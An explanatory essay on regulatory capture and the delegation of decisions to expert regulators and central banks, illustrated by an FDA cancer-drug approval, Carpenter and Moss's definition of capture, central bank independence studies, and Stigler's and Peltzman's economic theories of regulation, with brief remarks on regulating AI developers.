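# Do Specialist Regulators and Expert Advisers Serve the Public? Regulatory Capture, Expert Failure and the Oversight of AI

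## What specialist regulators and expert advisers do, and what capture means

Governments regularly face decisions that few ministers or legislators can judge for themselves, such as whether a drug works or how much capital a bank needs to survive a bad year. For many of these decisions, they rely on people trained in the field, who work through two kinds of institution. A specialist regulator is a public body with legal power over one field, including the power to write rules, grant or refuse permission, inspect and punish. An expert advisory body is a committee that gives a government technical advice but does not make the decision itself. Critics have complained for more than a century that such bodies end up working for the companies they oversee, and the complaint matters more now that governments are building bodies to test and regulate artificial intelligence.

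The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is a specialist regulator. A company may not sell a new medicine in the United States until the FDA approves it, and the agency also oversees vaccines, medical devices, cosmetics, tobacco and much of the food supply. Its Cellular, Tissue, and Gene Therapies Advisory Committee is an expert advisory body whose members come from outside the agency. They meet in public, hear from the company, FDA staff and patients, and then vote. The FDA often follows the vote but does not have to.

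### One decision, from evidence to ruling

In August 2026 the FDA approved Tudriqev, Replimune's treatment for advanced melanoma. It is a modified herpes virus that doctors inject into tumours, and is meant for patients whose skin cancer has kept growing despite immunotherapy.

The evidence came from a trial that the company, Replimune, ran with 140 patients. All of them received the virus together with nivolumab, an existing immunotherapy drug, so there was no comparison group. The FDA (2026) reported that 24% of the 91 patients evaluated responded to treatment, and that the median response lasted 14.1 months.

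FDA staff then reviewed the data and were not persuaded. The agency refused the drug in July 2025 and again in April 2026. When Replimune applied a third time, the reviewers described the trial's results as "not interpretable" because the company's method of assessing tumour response made the figures hard to verify, according to BioSpace's *Third time’s the charm for Replimune as melanoma drug earns FDA greenlight*.

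On 30 July 2026 the advisory committee voted 10 to 3 that the results were evaluable and clinically meaningful, though the radiologist Lawrence Schwartz, who voted yes, called the data "messy". The reviewers still recommended a third refusal. They wrote in a memo, quoted in Fierce Pharma's *FDA files reveal lingering concerns, contrasting views behind Replimune melanoma nod*, that the application still lacked "an adequate and well-controlled investigation". Asha Das, who directs the Office of Clinical Evaluation in the FDA's biologics centre, overruled them with the backing of the agency's cancer centre, and the FDA granted approval on 6 August.

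Replimune's drug received accelerated approval, which lets a company sell a drug on early evidence, provided that it runs a further trial to confirm the benefit. Replimune expects the main results of that trial in September 2030, according to BioSpace's *Replimune’s melanoma drug would have been rejected again*. The FDA may withdraw the drug if the results are disappointing.

So the company supplied the evidence, the staff assessed it, the committee advised, and a senior official made the decision. Less visibly, the agency also decides whether its advisers meet and what question they answer. The FDA's meeting of its cancer drug advisers on 30 April 2026 was the first drug-related committee meeting in nine months, according to McKenzie, in *First FDA ODAC meeting without Pazdur highlights conceptual challenges with trial*.

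A second case from the same week helps a little in judging how much the vote on Tudriqev mattered. On 29 July FDA advisers voted 9 to 3 against Capricor's cell therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a wasting disease of boys and young men. The FDA refused it in November, as BioSpace's *Capricor’s regulatory odyssey for DMD cell therapy hits second FDA rejection* reported. *FDA again turns back Capricor Duchenne cell therapy* (Wu, 2026) reported that the agency also accused the company of "serious data integrity violations"; Capricor stands by its data. Both rulings matched the advice, but FDA staff had also been sceptical of Capricor's therapy, so only Tudriqev shows a committee prevailing against the reviewers. New leadership at the FDA may also explain the Tudriqev decision. Eight weeks before the committee met, BioCentury (2026) reported that the new leaders had approved, revived or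 reopened at least seven therapies that had suffered setbacks under the previous commissioner, including Tudriqev.

### Two accounts of whom regulators serve

The public interest theory holds that regulation exists to correct market failures for the public's benefit. A company with no competitors can overcharge, and a patient cannot tell by looking at a drug whether it works. A regulator can cap the company's prices or require a trial of the drug. A. C. Pigou, an economist who favoured this view, still warned in 1920 that public authorities were liable to "ignorance, to sectional pressure and to personal corruption by private interest", in a passage that the blog Technology Liberation Front reprints.

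Capture theory holds that regulators come to serve the firms they regulate instead of the public. In the strong version that the economist George Stigler put forward in 1971, the industry wants the regulation and runs it for its own profit. The Texas Politics Project's *Capture Theory and Monopoly Control* gives the basic reason for capture. A few dollars a month on an electricity bill matter little to one household, but the millions at stake matter a great deal to the utility, so the utility takes part when the rules are written and the household does not.

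At first glance, Tudriqev looks like a case of regulatory capture. A company failed twice, came back, and won despite the objections of the agency's own scientists. Whether that is capture depends on what the word means, and people who use it seldom define it.

### A definition and a test

The political scientist Daniel Carpenter and the historian David Moss, in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), define capture as the result or process by which an industry, through its own intent and action, consistently or repeatedly turns regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. This can happen in the law itself or in the way an agency applies it. A single favour does not count as capture, and neither does a benefit that an industry gets by luck, through an official's mistake or as a by-product of a sensible rule. Officials may also come to see the world as the industry does, which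 the legal scholar James Kwak calls cultural capture. Under Carpenter and Moss's definition, this counts only if firms deliberately brought it about and the public lost by it.

Three requirements follow for anybody who alleges capture:

1. State what the public interest required, in terms specific enough that evidence or argument could prove the statement wrong.
2. Show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest.
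3. Show that the industry acted, with intent, to bring the move about, and that its action plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

An invented case shows why all three are necessary. Suppose a ferry company asks the maritime safety regulator to let it take its ships out of the water for hull inspection every three years instead of every two. The company loses a fortnight of sailings for each inspection. Its engineers meet the regulator's staff half a dozen times, and the regulator agrees. A newspaper learns of the meetings and the money saved, and calls the regulator captured.

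The law tells this regulator to keep passengers safe at reasonable cost, and that can serve here as the public interest. If past inspections found no more cracks in a hull's third year than in its second, the longer interval does not make passengers less safe, and it keeps the ferries running. The allegation of capture then fails at the second requirement, however hard the company lobbied and however much it gained.

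Suppose instead that the records show cracks spreading fast in the third year. The ruling was then a bad one, and the next question is what caused it. If the company threatened the regulator's director with a ruinous lawsuit, and the director then buried the surveyors' report, the evidence meets the third requirement. But perhaps the regulator had lost half its surveyors to a budget cut and stretched the interval for every operator because it could no longer staff the docks. In that case the company wanted and asked for the bad ruling but did not cause it. The newspaper's facts fit all of these histories equally well. Even if the director did give in to a threat, that is only one corrupted decision, and the definition requires a pattern.

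In 1927 the Federal Radio Commission refused to widen the band of frequencies open to American broadcasters, and later writers took this as proof that existing stations had got the commission to shut out competitors. According to *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, Wallach's review of the Carpenter and Moss volume, Moss and Jonathan Decker went back to the record and found that engineers feared interference, manufacturers feared that existing radios would become obsolete, and amateurs did not want to lose frequencies to commercial stations. The broadcasters were split over expansion, and some of them were its strongest supporters.

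### How hard the test is to pass

Wallach complains that hardly any case could meet Carpenter and Moss's standard. A business leaves much the same trail of meetings, submissions and favourable rulings whether it wins an argument fairly or gets its way improperly. Carpenter and Moss more or less concede the point. They accept that their standard will miss some real capture, but defend it on the ground that false diagnoses are currently the more common error. They think the Civil Aeronautics Board comes closest to meeting it. The Board controlled fares and routes for American airlines, and in forty years it never let a new carrier join the sixteen major ones it began with. Even there, they write, it remains hard to prove that the airlines' own efforts caused the policy.

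The first requirement is the most awkward, because people disagree about what the public interest is. *Regulatory Capture's Self‐Serving Application* reports that scholars have looked for an objective way to identify capture but have not found one, because the definition includes a value judgement. In an essay for ProMarket, Carpenter suggests getting round this by treating the laws that Congress has passed and the courts have upheld as the statement of what the public wants, then asking whether industry has pulled the agency away from them.

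That test gives an investigator something to check, but it can miss capture of the law itself, which Carpenter and Moss's own definition includes. An industry that wrote the statute to suit itself will look blameless when judged against that statute. The statute also doesn't always settle a dispute. In the Tudriqev case, the reviewers could cite the legal requirement for substantial evidence of effectiveness, and the official who overruled them could cite the flexibility that accelerated approval allows. Nothing in the published accounts shows that Replimune improperly steered the decision, so on this test the charge of capture is unproven.

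### Weak capture, strong capture and weakened rules

Carpenter and Moss treat capture as a matter of degree. Under weak capture, industry influence makes a regulation worse than it should be, but the public is still better off than with no regulation. Under strong capture, the damage is so great that the public would be better off scrapping the regulation, or replacing both it and the agency.

Moss and Carpenter, in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, the closing chapter of the same book, put this as arithmetic. If a regulation has benefits B and costs K, and capture causes a loss C, then, leaving aside a small threshold term that they include, the regulation is worth having if B − K is not negative, and capture is strong once B − K − C falls below zero. For example, if a rule has benefits of 100 and costs of 40 (the numbers are invented), capture can destroy up to 60 before the rule does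 more harm than good, so a loss of 20 is weak capture. If the benefits were only 45, a loss of 6 would be strong capture. The labels therefore describe what remains of the regulation's value and are a poor guide to how obedient the regulator is. An agency could act wholly on the industry's behalf and still be only weakly captured, if the public happened to come out ahead.

Carpenter's ProMarket essay uses "strong" more loosely, for cases where industry in effect writes and carries out the policy. Capture can be strong in one sense but not the other, and weighing a regulator's benefits against its harms is the better guide to whether it is worth keeping. Moss and Carpenter suspect that weak capture is widespread and strong capture rare. They base this judgement on the book's case studies, most of them American, and nobody has counted how often each kind occurs.

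The older theorists worried about regulation that protects established firms by keeping competitors out. Capture can also weaken the rules, which Carpenter and Moss call corrosive capture. A firm that cannot get a rule repealed may get it loosely drafted or rarely enforced, or may find a more lenient regulator to answer to. One of their examples is American mortgage lending, where two federal banking agencies ruled in the 1990s and early 2000s that state mortgage laws did not bind the banks they supervised. Carpenter and Moss think that most plausible cases of capture in recent decades have been of this kind.

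The right remedy depends on the kind of capture. If an industry is using a regulator to keep out competitors, abolishing the regulation may help the public. If the industry has weakened the regulation, abolishing it would remove what protection is left, and a new agency with firmer rules is the better answer. The US Interior Department, for example, replaced its offshore drilling regulator, the Minerals Management Service, after the Deepwater Horizon explosion and oil spill of 2010.

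### Other explanations of a bad decision

The Minerals Management Service also shows that capture can be easy to misdiagnose. Its staff had taken gifts and bribes from the industry, and most observers called it captured. But Christopher Carrigan, who studied its history for the Carpenter and Moss volume, found that much of the pressure to drill came from voters and elected legislators, who had given the agency aims that were hard to reconcile. When it rushed to open 5.8 million acres of the Gulf of Mexico, it was acting on a broad public consensus. Such political pressure can produce the same ruling an oil company would have asked for. Politicians can also influence an agency through appointments. Sanford Gordon and Catherine Hafer found that a change of political leadership altered how the federal mine safety agency enforced its rules, beyond any influence from the mining companies.

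Advice can be too narrow because committee members see a problem through their own disciplines and answer the question they are given, though they sometimes answer a different one. At the April 2026 cancer meeting, advisers voted 6 to 3 against an AstraZeneca breast cancer drug. Harpreet Singh, a former FDA cancer official who attended, thought the panel had become fixated on whether patients lived longer, which the trial was too small to establish.

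Agencies also run short of staff or money, like the ferry regulator that could no longer send surveyors to the docks. An agency in that position may approve what it cannot check, or delay sound applications.

A regulator can also be too cautious. The public sees the victims of a dangerous drug that an agency approved, but rarely sees the people who died waiting for a useful one, so officials have reason to fear the first mistake more than the second. Reviewers refused Tudriqev in July 2025 and April 2026, and they were right if the confirmatory trial shows that it doesn't help. If the trial shows that it does, the refusals kept it from melanoma patients with few other options for more than a year.

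## Why governments hand decisions to experts

Most governments leave decisions such as approving drugs and setting interest rates to specialist bodies, even though these bodies can go wrong in many ways and voters could throw out ministers who made the decisions badly. Governments do this for reasons that have nothing to do with pleasing an industry.

The most obvious reason is expertise. Few ministers could judge for themselves whether Replimune measured its patients' tumours reliably. But a minister could take a committee's advice and still make the decision, so expertise alone is a better argument for taking advice than for giving up power. The case for giving up power depends on how politicians would use it.

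The costs of some policies arrive only after the next election. Governments tend to favour low interest rates, according to *Central Bank Independence and Inflation* (2026), a post by Colombia's central bank, BanRep. Low rates raise demand and make public debt easier to finance, even if they lead to higher inflation in the long run. An official with a long fixed term has no election to win and can put up with being unpopular in the meantime.

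### Promises that a government would be tempted to break

Even a well-meaning government with excellent advisers has trouble keeping some promises. In 1977 the economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott showed that the best plan when a government announces it may no longer be the best once people have acted on it. Robert Barro and David Gordon applied the idea to inflation in 1983. In the speech *Central bank independence*, Nagel (2026), president of Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank, traces the modern case for independence to these two papers, though none of the four economists had independent central banks in mind.

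An example with invented numbers shows how the trap works. Workers and firms agree on wages for the coming year based on the inflation they expect. If prices then rise faster than expected, labour becomes cheaper in real terms, so firms hire more and output rises for a while. Suppose the government gains 4 units from each percentage point of surprise inflation, but loses half the square of the total inflation rate, which is 8 units at 4% inflation.

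A government promises zero inflation, and everybody believes it. If it keeps its word, it gains nothing and loses nothing. If it lets inflation reach 4%, it gains 16 from the surprise and loses 8 from the inflation, a net gain of 8. Workers can work this out, so they expect 4% and ask for wages to match. Keeping inflation at zero would then cause a slump and a loss of 16, while 4% inflation brings a loss of only 8, so the government chooses 4%. Nobody is surprised, output is no higher, and the country is 8 worse off than if people had been able to trust the promise.

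In 1985, Kenneth Rogoff proposed solving this problem by handing monetary policy to a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the public does. If the banker in the example gives the harm from inflation four times as much weight, the inflation rate he is tempted to choose drops from 4% to 1%. People then expect 1%, and the harm to the country falls from 8 to 0.5.

The same problem arises whenever investors have to rely on a government's promise. A company that builds a water network cannot remove the pipes, so a government could promise it fair prices and then cut them before an election. A company that foresees this won't build. An independent price regulator makes the promise easier to believe.

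### Votes and reputations

In *Bureaucrats or Politicians?* (2007), the economists Alesina and Tabellini use a small mathematical model to examine which decisions governments should hand over to officials. In the model, politicians want to win the next election, while top officials, such as central bank governors, want professional peers and future employers to think them competent. Alesina and Tabellini do not assume that officials are cleverer or more public-spirited than politicians.

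In the model, the result of a policy, y, is the sum of the policymaker's ability, effort and luck:

y = θ + a + ε

Here θ is ability, a is effort and ε is luck. Policymakers dislike effort, and they choose how hard to work before they know how good they will be at the job. Everybody else sees only y. Since observers can't separate ability from effort, policymakers can look more able by working harder.

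Every improvement in the result helps the official a little, because it raises other people's estimate of the official's ability. The size of the benefit depends on how much the result reveals about that ability. If σ²θ is the variance of ability among people who might hold the job and σ²ε is the variance of luck, the reward per unit of extra effort is σ²θ / (σ²θ + σ²ε).

The politician only has to beat the result voters would expect from an average replacement. Extra effort helps only if it turns a narrow loss into a narrow win. The reward for that effort is 1/√(2π(σ²θ + σ²ε)), the height of a bell curve at its centre, which falls as ability or luck varies more.

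Suppose the variance of luck is 1 and the two careers are equally valuable. For a job that almost anyone can do, with a variance in ability of 0.25, the official's reward for extra effort is 0.2 and the politician's is 0.36, so the politician works harder. For a difficult job, with a variance in ability of 4, the rewards are 0.8 and 0.18 respectively, so the official works harder. Alesina and Tabellini would therefore give officials the tasks for which ability matters more than effort, or for which it is uncertain in advance whether the policymaker has the ability. They add that fellow professionals can judge technical work better than voters can.

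The actual division of labour between politicians and experts fits this fairly well. In Britain, for example, politicians set the inflation target and the Bank of England sets the interest rate to meet it. Foreign policy is an exception, because politicians usually run it even though it is difficult and people differ greatly in their talent for it.

Alesina and Tabellini's model also depends on the assumption that future employers, including private ones, value an official for meeting the organisation's stated goals. An employer in the regulated industry might value an official for something else.

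### Who gains, who loses, and who decides what matters

The argument for officials weakens when the task is to divide something up. Alesina and Tabellini imagine three voters and a cake. A politician needs only two votes, so two voters get half each and the third gets nothing. The politician can also win with a smaller cake, because the two favoured voters do not know whether a challenger would include them. An official's reputation depends on the size of the whole cake, not on who gets which slice. Voters who do not yet know which side they will be on are therefore still better off with an official, provided the official has firm instructions to cut equal slices.

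If nobody can write down instructions for a fair division, or trust the official to follow them, the shares become arbitrary, and cautious voters may prefer a politician, who has to give something to at least two of the three. In India the instructions were clear enough. An independent Finance Commission shares out revenue among the states by set criteria such as poverty, while a Planning Commission of politicians and ministers did a similar job. In a comparison cited by Alesina and Tabellini, Stuti Khemani found that the Finance Commission's transfers matched the stated aims of equity better.

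Politicians have a selfish reason to keep such tasks, since handing out benefits wins elections. This may be why governments almost never delegate taxation, even though they break promises about taxes too. The American economist Alan Blinder suggested in 1997 that an independent agency could take over parts of fiscal policy, and an Australian business group proposed something similar for tax in 1999.

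Governments also have respectable reasons to delegate. In a sequel under the same title, Alesina and Tabellini (2008) conclude that officials are preferable where short-termism is a danger or where vested interests have a lot at stake. Capture theorists would expect trouble in the second case, but the two views conflict less than they seem to, because an industry that would have captured the agency might have found the minister even easier to win over. The sequel favours politicians when society's preferences are uncertain and flexibility is valuable. It also favours them when one policy has to fit with others and the losers need compensation, since a pollution regulator can close a factory but can't offer the town a new railway station.

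All this rests on a distinction between technical and value judgements. A technical judgement is about what is true or what will happen, and evidence can show it to be wrong. A value judgement is about which outcome is better, or how much of one good thing to give up for another. How far a rise in interest rates would reduce inflation is a technical question, but how much unemployment a country should accept to reduce it is a question of value. In the Tudriqev case, radiologists could say whether the tumour measurements were sound, but their training gave them no special authority on how much uncertainty a dying patient should be free to accept.

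The usual arrangement, in which politicians set the goal and experts choose the means, only partly maintains this distinction. The economist Adam Posen points out that monetary policy has winners and losers. A rise in interest rates helps savers and hurts borrowers, and a central bank that returns inflation to target quickly distributes the hardship differently from one that does it slowly.

### What happened when central banks became independent

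Central banks offer the best test of delegation, because many countries have changed the laws governing them and all publish inflation figures. Alesina and Summers (1993), in *Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance*, compared sixteen rich countries and found that those with more independent central banks had lower and steadier inflation. They found little sign that independence affected growth or unemployment.

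The Congressional Research Service's *Central Bank Independence and Economic Performance* lists some objections to the evidence that independent central banks lower inflation. The statistics may identify only the immediate reason for low inflation, and researchers had to turn legal wording into scores. Posen's objection was the most damaging. Countries whose financial firms strongly oppose inflation may get both an independent central bank and low inflation, in which case independence itself does not lower inflation.

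Campillo and Miron (1997), in *Why Does Inflation Differ across Countries?*, tested central bank independence against other explanations of inflation, using data from 1973 to 1994. They scored independence from 0 to 1 based on central bank law. With no other factors included, a score one standard deviation higher went with inflation about 1.2 percentage points lower in eighteen rich countries. Across all 62 countries, higher scores went with higher inflation, though the relation was too weak to mean much. When they added eight other factors, including past inflation, openness to trade, political instability and government debt, the effect in the rich countries fell by more than half and was no longer distinguishable from zero.

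That result is evidence against the simple claim that central bank independence lowers inflation, but it is weaker than it looks. Campillo and Miron estimated ten numbers from eighteen rich countries, so they had little chance of detecting a modest effect. Controlling for inflation before 1973 may have removed part of any effect of independence, since the Bundesbank had been independent since 1957. Posen's rival explanation, the financial sector's opposition to inflation, also accounted for little of the variation they studied.

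As countries reformed their central banks, later researchers could use a better method, following the same country before and after a change in the law. Athanasopoulos, Masciandaro and Romelli (2025), in *Long run inflation*, did this for 155 countries from 1972 to 2023, when 348 reforms increased central bank independence and 95 reduced it. They estimate that a rich country moving from the least independent quarter to the most independent would eventually have annual inflation 3.7 percentage points lower. For a developing country, it would be 10.3 points lower. They also used a statistical technique meant to allow for the possibility that falling inflation prompts reform.

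*Do central bank reforms lead to more monetary discipline?*, a European Central Bank paper by Jung, Romelli and Farvaque covering the same countries and years, found that larger reforms took ten years to have their full effect on the growth of the money supply, and that the effect was strongest in democracies. It also reports the main result of *When Does Policy Reform Work?* (Acemoglu, Johnson and colleagues, 2008), that reform does little where constraints on leaders are so weak that they can undermine it, or where constraints are already strong enough to have kept policy sound.

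A study of 37 advanced economies found that the general quality of a country's institutions mattered but central bank independence did not, according to the abstract reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *What matters for central banks?* (2025). Nagel, whose institution is an interested party, acknowledges work that found a significant effect in only a minority of more than 100 countries. Still, Eijffinger and de Haan's survey of the field, *Central Bank Independence and Accountability* (2026), concludes that most recent studies of changes in the law link independence to lower inflation.

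Part of the disagreement probably comes from measuring laws when conduct is what matters. Bolhuis, Mano and Thorell (2026), in *The Macroeconomic Consequences of Undermining Central Bank Independence*, instead examined 132 changes of governor in 28 economies between 2000 and 2024, using press reports to decide which were politically motivated. They classified 50 this way, including Argentina's in 2023, when the president-elect chose an ally of his future economy minister.

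Inflation was higher and more volatile under the political appointees. Professional forecasters expected an ordinary governor to raise interest rates by about 0.73 points for each extra point of expected inflation, and a political appointee by only about 0.5. After the announcement of a political change, short-term interest rates fell, inflation rose and economic growth picked up, so the temptation described in the theory seems real. Long-term inflation expectations rose by half a point to a point when the new governor held unorthodox views about monetary policy, but did not change when a political appointee held orthodox ones. Legal independence scores showed no relation to how often political changes occurred.

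The study has limits. Its estimates are imprecise, and deciding what counts as political takes judgement. In four emerging economies, at least three-quarters of the changes were political. It allows for earlier economic trends and leaves out wars and periods of emergency lending by the International Monetary Fund, but a government that installs a pliant governor may also be making other bad decisions.

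Political pressure on a central bank can also do damage without raising expected inflation. Nagel describes research by two Bundesbank economists on President Trump's attacks since 2025 on the Federal Reserve, the American central bank. When the pressure increased, share prices and the dollar fell and the price of gold rose, but inflation expectations did not go up. Investors seemed to be worrying about American institutions more generally.

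### Why the result may not carry over

Controlling inflation is unusually well suited to delegation because a government can state the goal as one number and anybody can compare it with the inflation figures published every month. Most specialist regulators have no comparable measure. A drug regulator is supposed to keep bad medicines out and let good ones in quickly, but a stricter standard of evidence helps with the first aim and slows the second, and no monthly figure shows how well the regulator balances them.

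In Alesina and Tabellini's model, that amounts to adding noise. In the difficult job, raising the variance of luck from 1 to 16 cuts the official's reward for extra effort from 0.8 to 0.2, and the politician's from 0.18 to 0.09. The official still works harder, but the official's reward is now about twice the politician's, down from more than four times, and with enough noise the advantage disappears.

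Officials also need an agreed goal before they can build a reputation for meeting it. When a law sets several goals, as it did for America's offshore drilling regulator, and the legislature doesn't rank them, officials have to decide which comes first. That is a value judgement that voters can't reverse at the next election. Eijffinger and de Haan want governments to be able to penalise central banks that miss their objectives, but it is hard to see how a government could do the same to a body when nobody agrees whether it has failed.

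Central banks may also have had unusual political luck. If Posen is right that independence survives only with organised support, they could seek that support from banks and other financial firms that dislike inflation. For a regulator of medicines or oil rigs, the best-organised interest group is the companies it regulates.

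## How organised industries win favourable regulation

Companies are usually better organised than their customers, and economists can explain this without assuming corruption. A household has far less at stake in a regulator's decision than a utility does, and would have to coordinate with far more people.

In *The theory of economic regulation*, Stigler (1971) estimated that the quotas restricting American oil imports in the 1960s cost the country at least $5 billion a year, which was about $25 for each of some 200 million Americans. To fight the quotas, a motorist first had to learn that they existed, work out their effect on petrol prices, and find out which candidates for Congress opposed them, which hardly anybody would do for $25 a year.

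The economist Sam Peltzman, Stigler's student and later his colleague, traces this part of the argument to Anthony Downs, who wrote in 1957 that voters have good reason to stay ignorant of most policies. In *How George Stigler Changed the Analysis of Regulation* (Chicago Booth Review, 1993), Peltzman adds a second obstacle, described by Mancur Olson in 1965, which is that even people who know what they want may not act together to get it. If a campaign gets a quota abolished, prices fall for everybody, including those who gave nothing to the campaign. Each consumer therefore does best by leaving the work to others. Economists call this free riding, and if enough people do it there is no campaign.

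Free riding is less of a problem for a small group. Suppose five firms share the benefit of an import restriction worth $10 million a year, and lobbying for it costs $1 million. The biggest firm has 40% of the market and gains $4 million, so it would pay for the whole campaign itself if it had to. Ten million customers lose $1.20 each, or $12 million in total. That is more than the firms gain, but no customer has a reason to spend more than $1.20 on stopping the restriction.

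Trade associations can also keep members by selling them useful services, though Stigler noted that nobody had tested this idea. He conjectured that an industry with a few large firms could probably raise more for lobbying than one with many small ones.

### What an industry wants from the state

Stigler's main claim was that an industry usually acquires its own regulation, which is then "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". He treated regulation as a product that politicians supply and industries buy. A government can give an industry money, keep out new competitors, fix prices, or influence the sale of related products. Butter producers, for instance, would like the government to suppress margarine and encourage bread.

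An industry can seek cash from the government, and American airlines collected $1.5 billion in airmail subsidies up to 1968, but a subsidy attracts new firms, which then take a share of it. Stigler used this to explain why the oil industry had import quotas instead. The official reason for the quotas was national defence, but a tariff would have protected domestic oil just as well and brought the Treasury some revenue. He reckoned that refiners would have been equally happy with $2.5 billion in cash, half of what the quotas cost consumers, if they had not had to share it with every new refinery.

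He therefore expected any industry with enough political power to try to control who could enter it. The Civil Aeronautics Board fitted this prediction, as it never let a new carrier join the major airlines. Road haulage did too. The number of federally licensed carriers fell for decades, even though the freight they carried grew enormously and truckers filed more than 5,000 applications a year. Price control also helps existing firms, because without it a haulier with one licence could keep adding trucks and undercutting the others. People who oppose licensing AI developers similarly expect the leading AI companies to try to control entry to their industry.

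In return for these favours, the industry gives politicians votes and resources such as campaign contributions, fund-raising and jobs for party workers. A representative who sides with the public and refuses ten large industries their favours will face ten industries working for a more obliging successor. The people who would benefit from the refusals won't make up for this, because voters choose a candidate every few years on a whole package of issues, and few of them decide on the basis of oil quotas or unnecessary navy shipyards.

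Stigler thought industries got only some of what they wanted from regulation. Oil import quotas gave small refiners a larger allowance relative to their size than large ones, because small firms also had votes and supporters in Congress. Outsiders had a say too, for example when railways tried to close unprofitable lines.

### Trucks, barbers and electricity

Stigler tested the theory on limits on truck weights. By the early 1930s every American state limited the size and weight of trucks, which were taking short-distance freight from the railways. In Texas and Louisiana, a truck that served only one railway station could carry 14,000 pounds, but a truck that linked two stations, and so competed with the trains, could carry only 7,000.

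To see whether there was a wider pattern, he compared each state's weight limits with the number of trucks farmers owned, the average length of rail freight journeys, and the proportion of highways with good surfaces. States allowed heavier trucks where farmers owned more trucks, where rail journeys were longer and trucks therefore threatened the railways less, and where the roads were better. All three relationships were statistically significant.

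This fits the theory, but it also fits more ordinary explanations. A highway department that cared only about its roads would let heavier trucks onto better surfaces. In *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, Carrigan and Coglianese report Daniel Carpenter's objection to the railway result. Freight travels further in thinly populated states, where heavy trucks endanger fewer people, so a government that cared only about safety might have set the same limits.

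Stigler's second test was about occupational licensing, which bars people without a licence from jobs such as barber, dentist or embalmer. He expected states to license an occupation earlier if it was large, and so had many votes, and if its members lived in big cities, where they could organise easily. He described his own results as "not robust". Over half of his estimates were statistically insignificant, and when he combined the occupations, city living predicted early licensing but size did not. His data were also crude. For example, he used the number of barbers in 1930, although fourteen states had begun licensing them by 1910.

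Stigler's most interesting result was that states with more livestock relative to their rural population licensed vets later. Vets' customers are mostly livestock farmers and so can organise, and one would expect this delay if they resisted paying more. But Carrigan and Coglianese point out that licensing may simply have come first where customers most needed protection from bad practitioners, and those places could also have been cities.

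An earlier study by Stigler and Claire Friedland had done more to shake economists' faith in regulation. In 1962 they asked whether state regulation had made electricity cheaper. About a third of the states did not yet regulate it in the early 1920s, so Stigler and Friedland could compare prices in regulated and unregulated states, allowing for differences in income, urbanisation, fuel costs and hydroelectric power. Prices differed by less than 5%, too little to be distinguished from chance. They concluded that all the regulatory activity was "conclusive proof, not of effective regulation, but of the desire to regulate" (reprinted in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day*, 2023).

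According to Chicago Booth Review, Stigler and Friedland miscoded the variable that marked the regulated states and used the wrong kind of logarithm. These errors made the effect of regulation look far smaller than it was. When Peltzman reran the figures correctly, regulation appeared to have cut electricity prices by about a fourth and raised output by over half. The estimate was still statistically weak, so it does not prove that regulation worked. But the study had helped persuade a generation of economists that regulators achieved nothing, and its corrected results hint, if anything, that they helped consumers a good deal.

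In 1962, before he came to believe in capture, Stigler thought regulators were mostly ineffective because customers and capital could go elsewhere. He gave up this view reluctantly. When Peltzman's doctoral research showed that federal deposit insurance had sharply reduced the number of new banks, Stigler told him, "Come back in another 6 months with the right answer," as Peltzman recalls in a paper quoted by Conversable Economist. By 1971 Stigler was citing the research himself as evidence that regulators had cut entry into banking by 60%.

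Later studies supported the theory more firmly than the electricity paper had. William Jordan reviewed the evidence in 1972 and found that regulation usually made little difference to monopolies but raised prices in industries that would otherwise have been competitive, such as transport, as one would expect if regulators look after sellers. In *Regulatory capture and the price of electricity*, Upadhyaya and Mixon (1995) used data over time and concluded that regulators were more likely to respond to the electricity companies' concerns, and that they stepped in when prices and profits were falling.

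Timing probably also helped the theory gain acceptance. *Assessing Stigler's Economic Theory of Regulation*, Coglianese's essay in The Regulatory Review, reports that 77% of Americans trusted the federal government to do right most of the time in 1964, a share that fell to 36% within a decade.

### A price between monopoly and competition

In Stigler's theory, the industry outbids the public for favourable regulation. Peltzman (1976), in *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation*, put the theory into mathematical form and found that the winner does not normally take everything. In his model, the regulator sets the price to gain as much political support as possible, given that producers offer more support when their profits rise and consumers offer less when the price rises.

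A simplified example shows how this works. Suppose that at a price of p dollars customers buy q = 100 − p units, and that each unit costs $20 to make. The industry's profit is (p − 20)(100 − p). Consumer surplus, the difference between what buyers would have been willing to pay and what they do pay, is (100 − p)²/2. The regulator's support S is profit plus w times consumer surplus:

S = (p − 20)(100 − p) + w(100 − p)²/2

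Here w is the political weight of a dollar in a consumer's pocket compared with a dollar of profit. If consumers are ignorant and badly organised, w is well below 1. Support is greatest where a small change in price no longer alters it, which is where 120 − 2p − w(100 − p) = 0. Solving for the price gives:

p = (120 − 100w)/(2 − w)

| Weight on consumers (w) | Price | Profit | Consumer surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
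| 0 | $60 | $1,600 | $800 |
| 0.5 | $46.70 | $1,422 | $1,422 |
| 1 | $20 | $0 | $3,200 |

If consumers have no influence, the regulator sets the price a monopolist would choose. If a dollar to consumers counts as much as a dollar to the industry, the regulator sets the price at cost, as competition would. If consumers' influence falls between these extremes, so does the price.

Price changes at the two extremes show why regulators compromise. Cutting the monopoly price from $60 to $59 costs the industry only $1 in profit and gives consumers $40.50. Even a regulator who hardly cares about consumers will make that cut, because it wins their goodwill with little loss to the industry. At the other extreme, raising the price from $20 to $21 gives the industry $79 and costs consumers $79.50, so the regulator will raise the price unless consumers count for almost as much as producers. Peltzman concluded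 that an industry does worse from a government-run cartel than from a private one, if it could keep a private one together.

The example also suggests which industries governments will regulate. If w is 0.5, moving to the best price raises support from 2,000 to 2,133 in a monopoly and from 1,600 to 2,133 in a competitive industry. But where a handful of firms already charge $50, support is 2,125, so a government gains almost nothing by regulating. Peltzman thought this might be why American governments regulated both natural monopolies, such as railways and telephones, and competitive trades, such as taxis and barbers. He admitted that it did not explain why they left so many competitive shops and manufacturers unregulated.

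A regulator will also make customers bear part of the industry's loss when costs rise. If the cost per unit rises from $20 to $30 and w is 0.5, the regulated price goes up by about $6.70, whereas a monopolist would add only $5. Profit and consumer surplus each fall by $333. Peltzman therefore expected regulators to lean towards producers in a slump and consumers in a boom.

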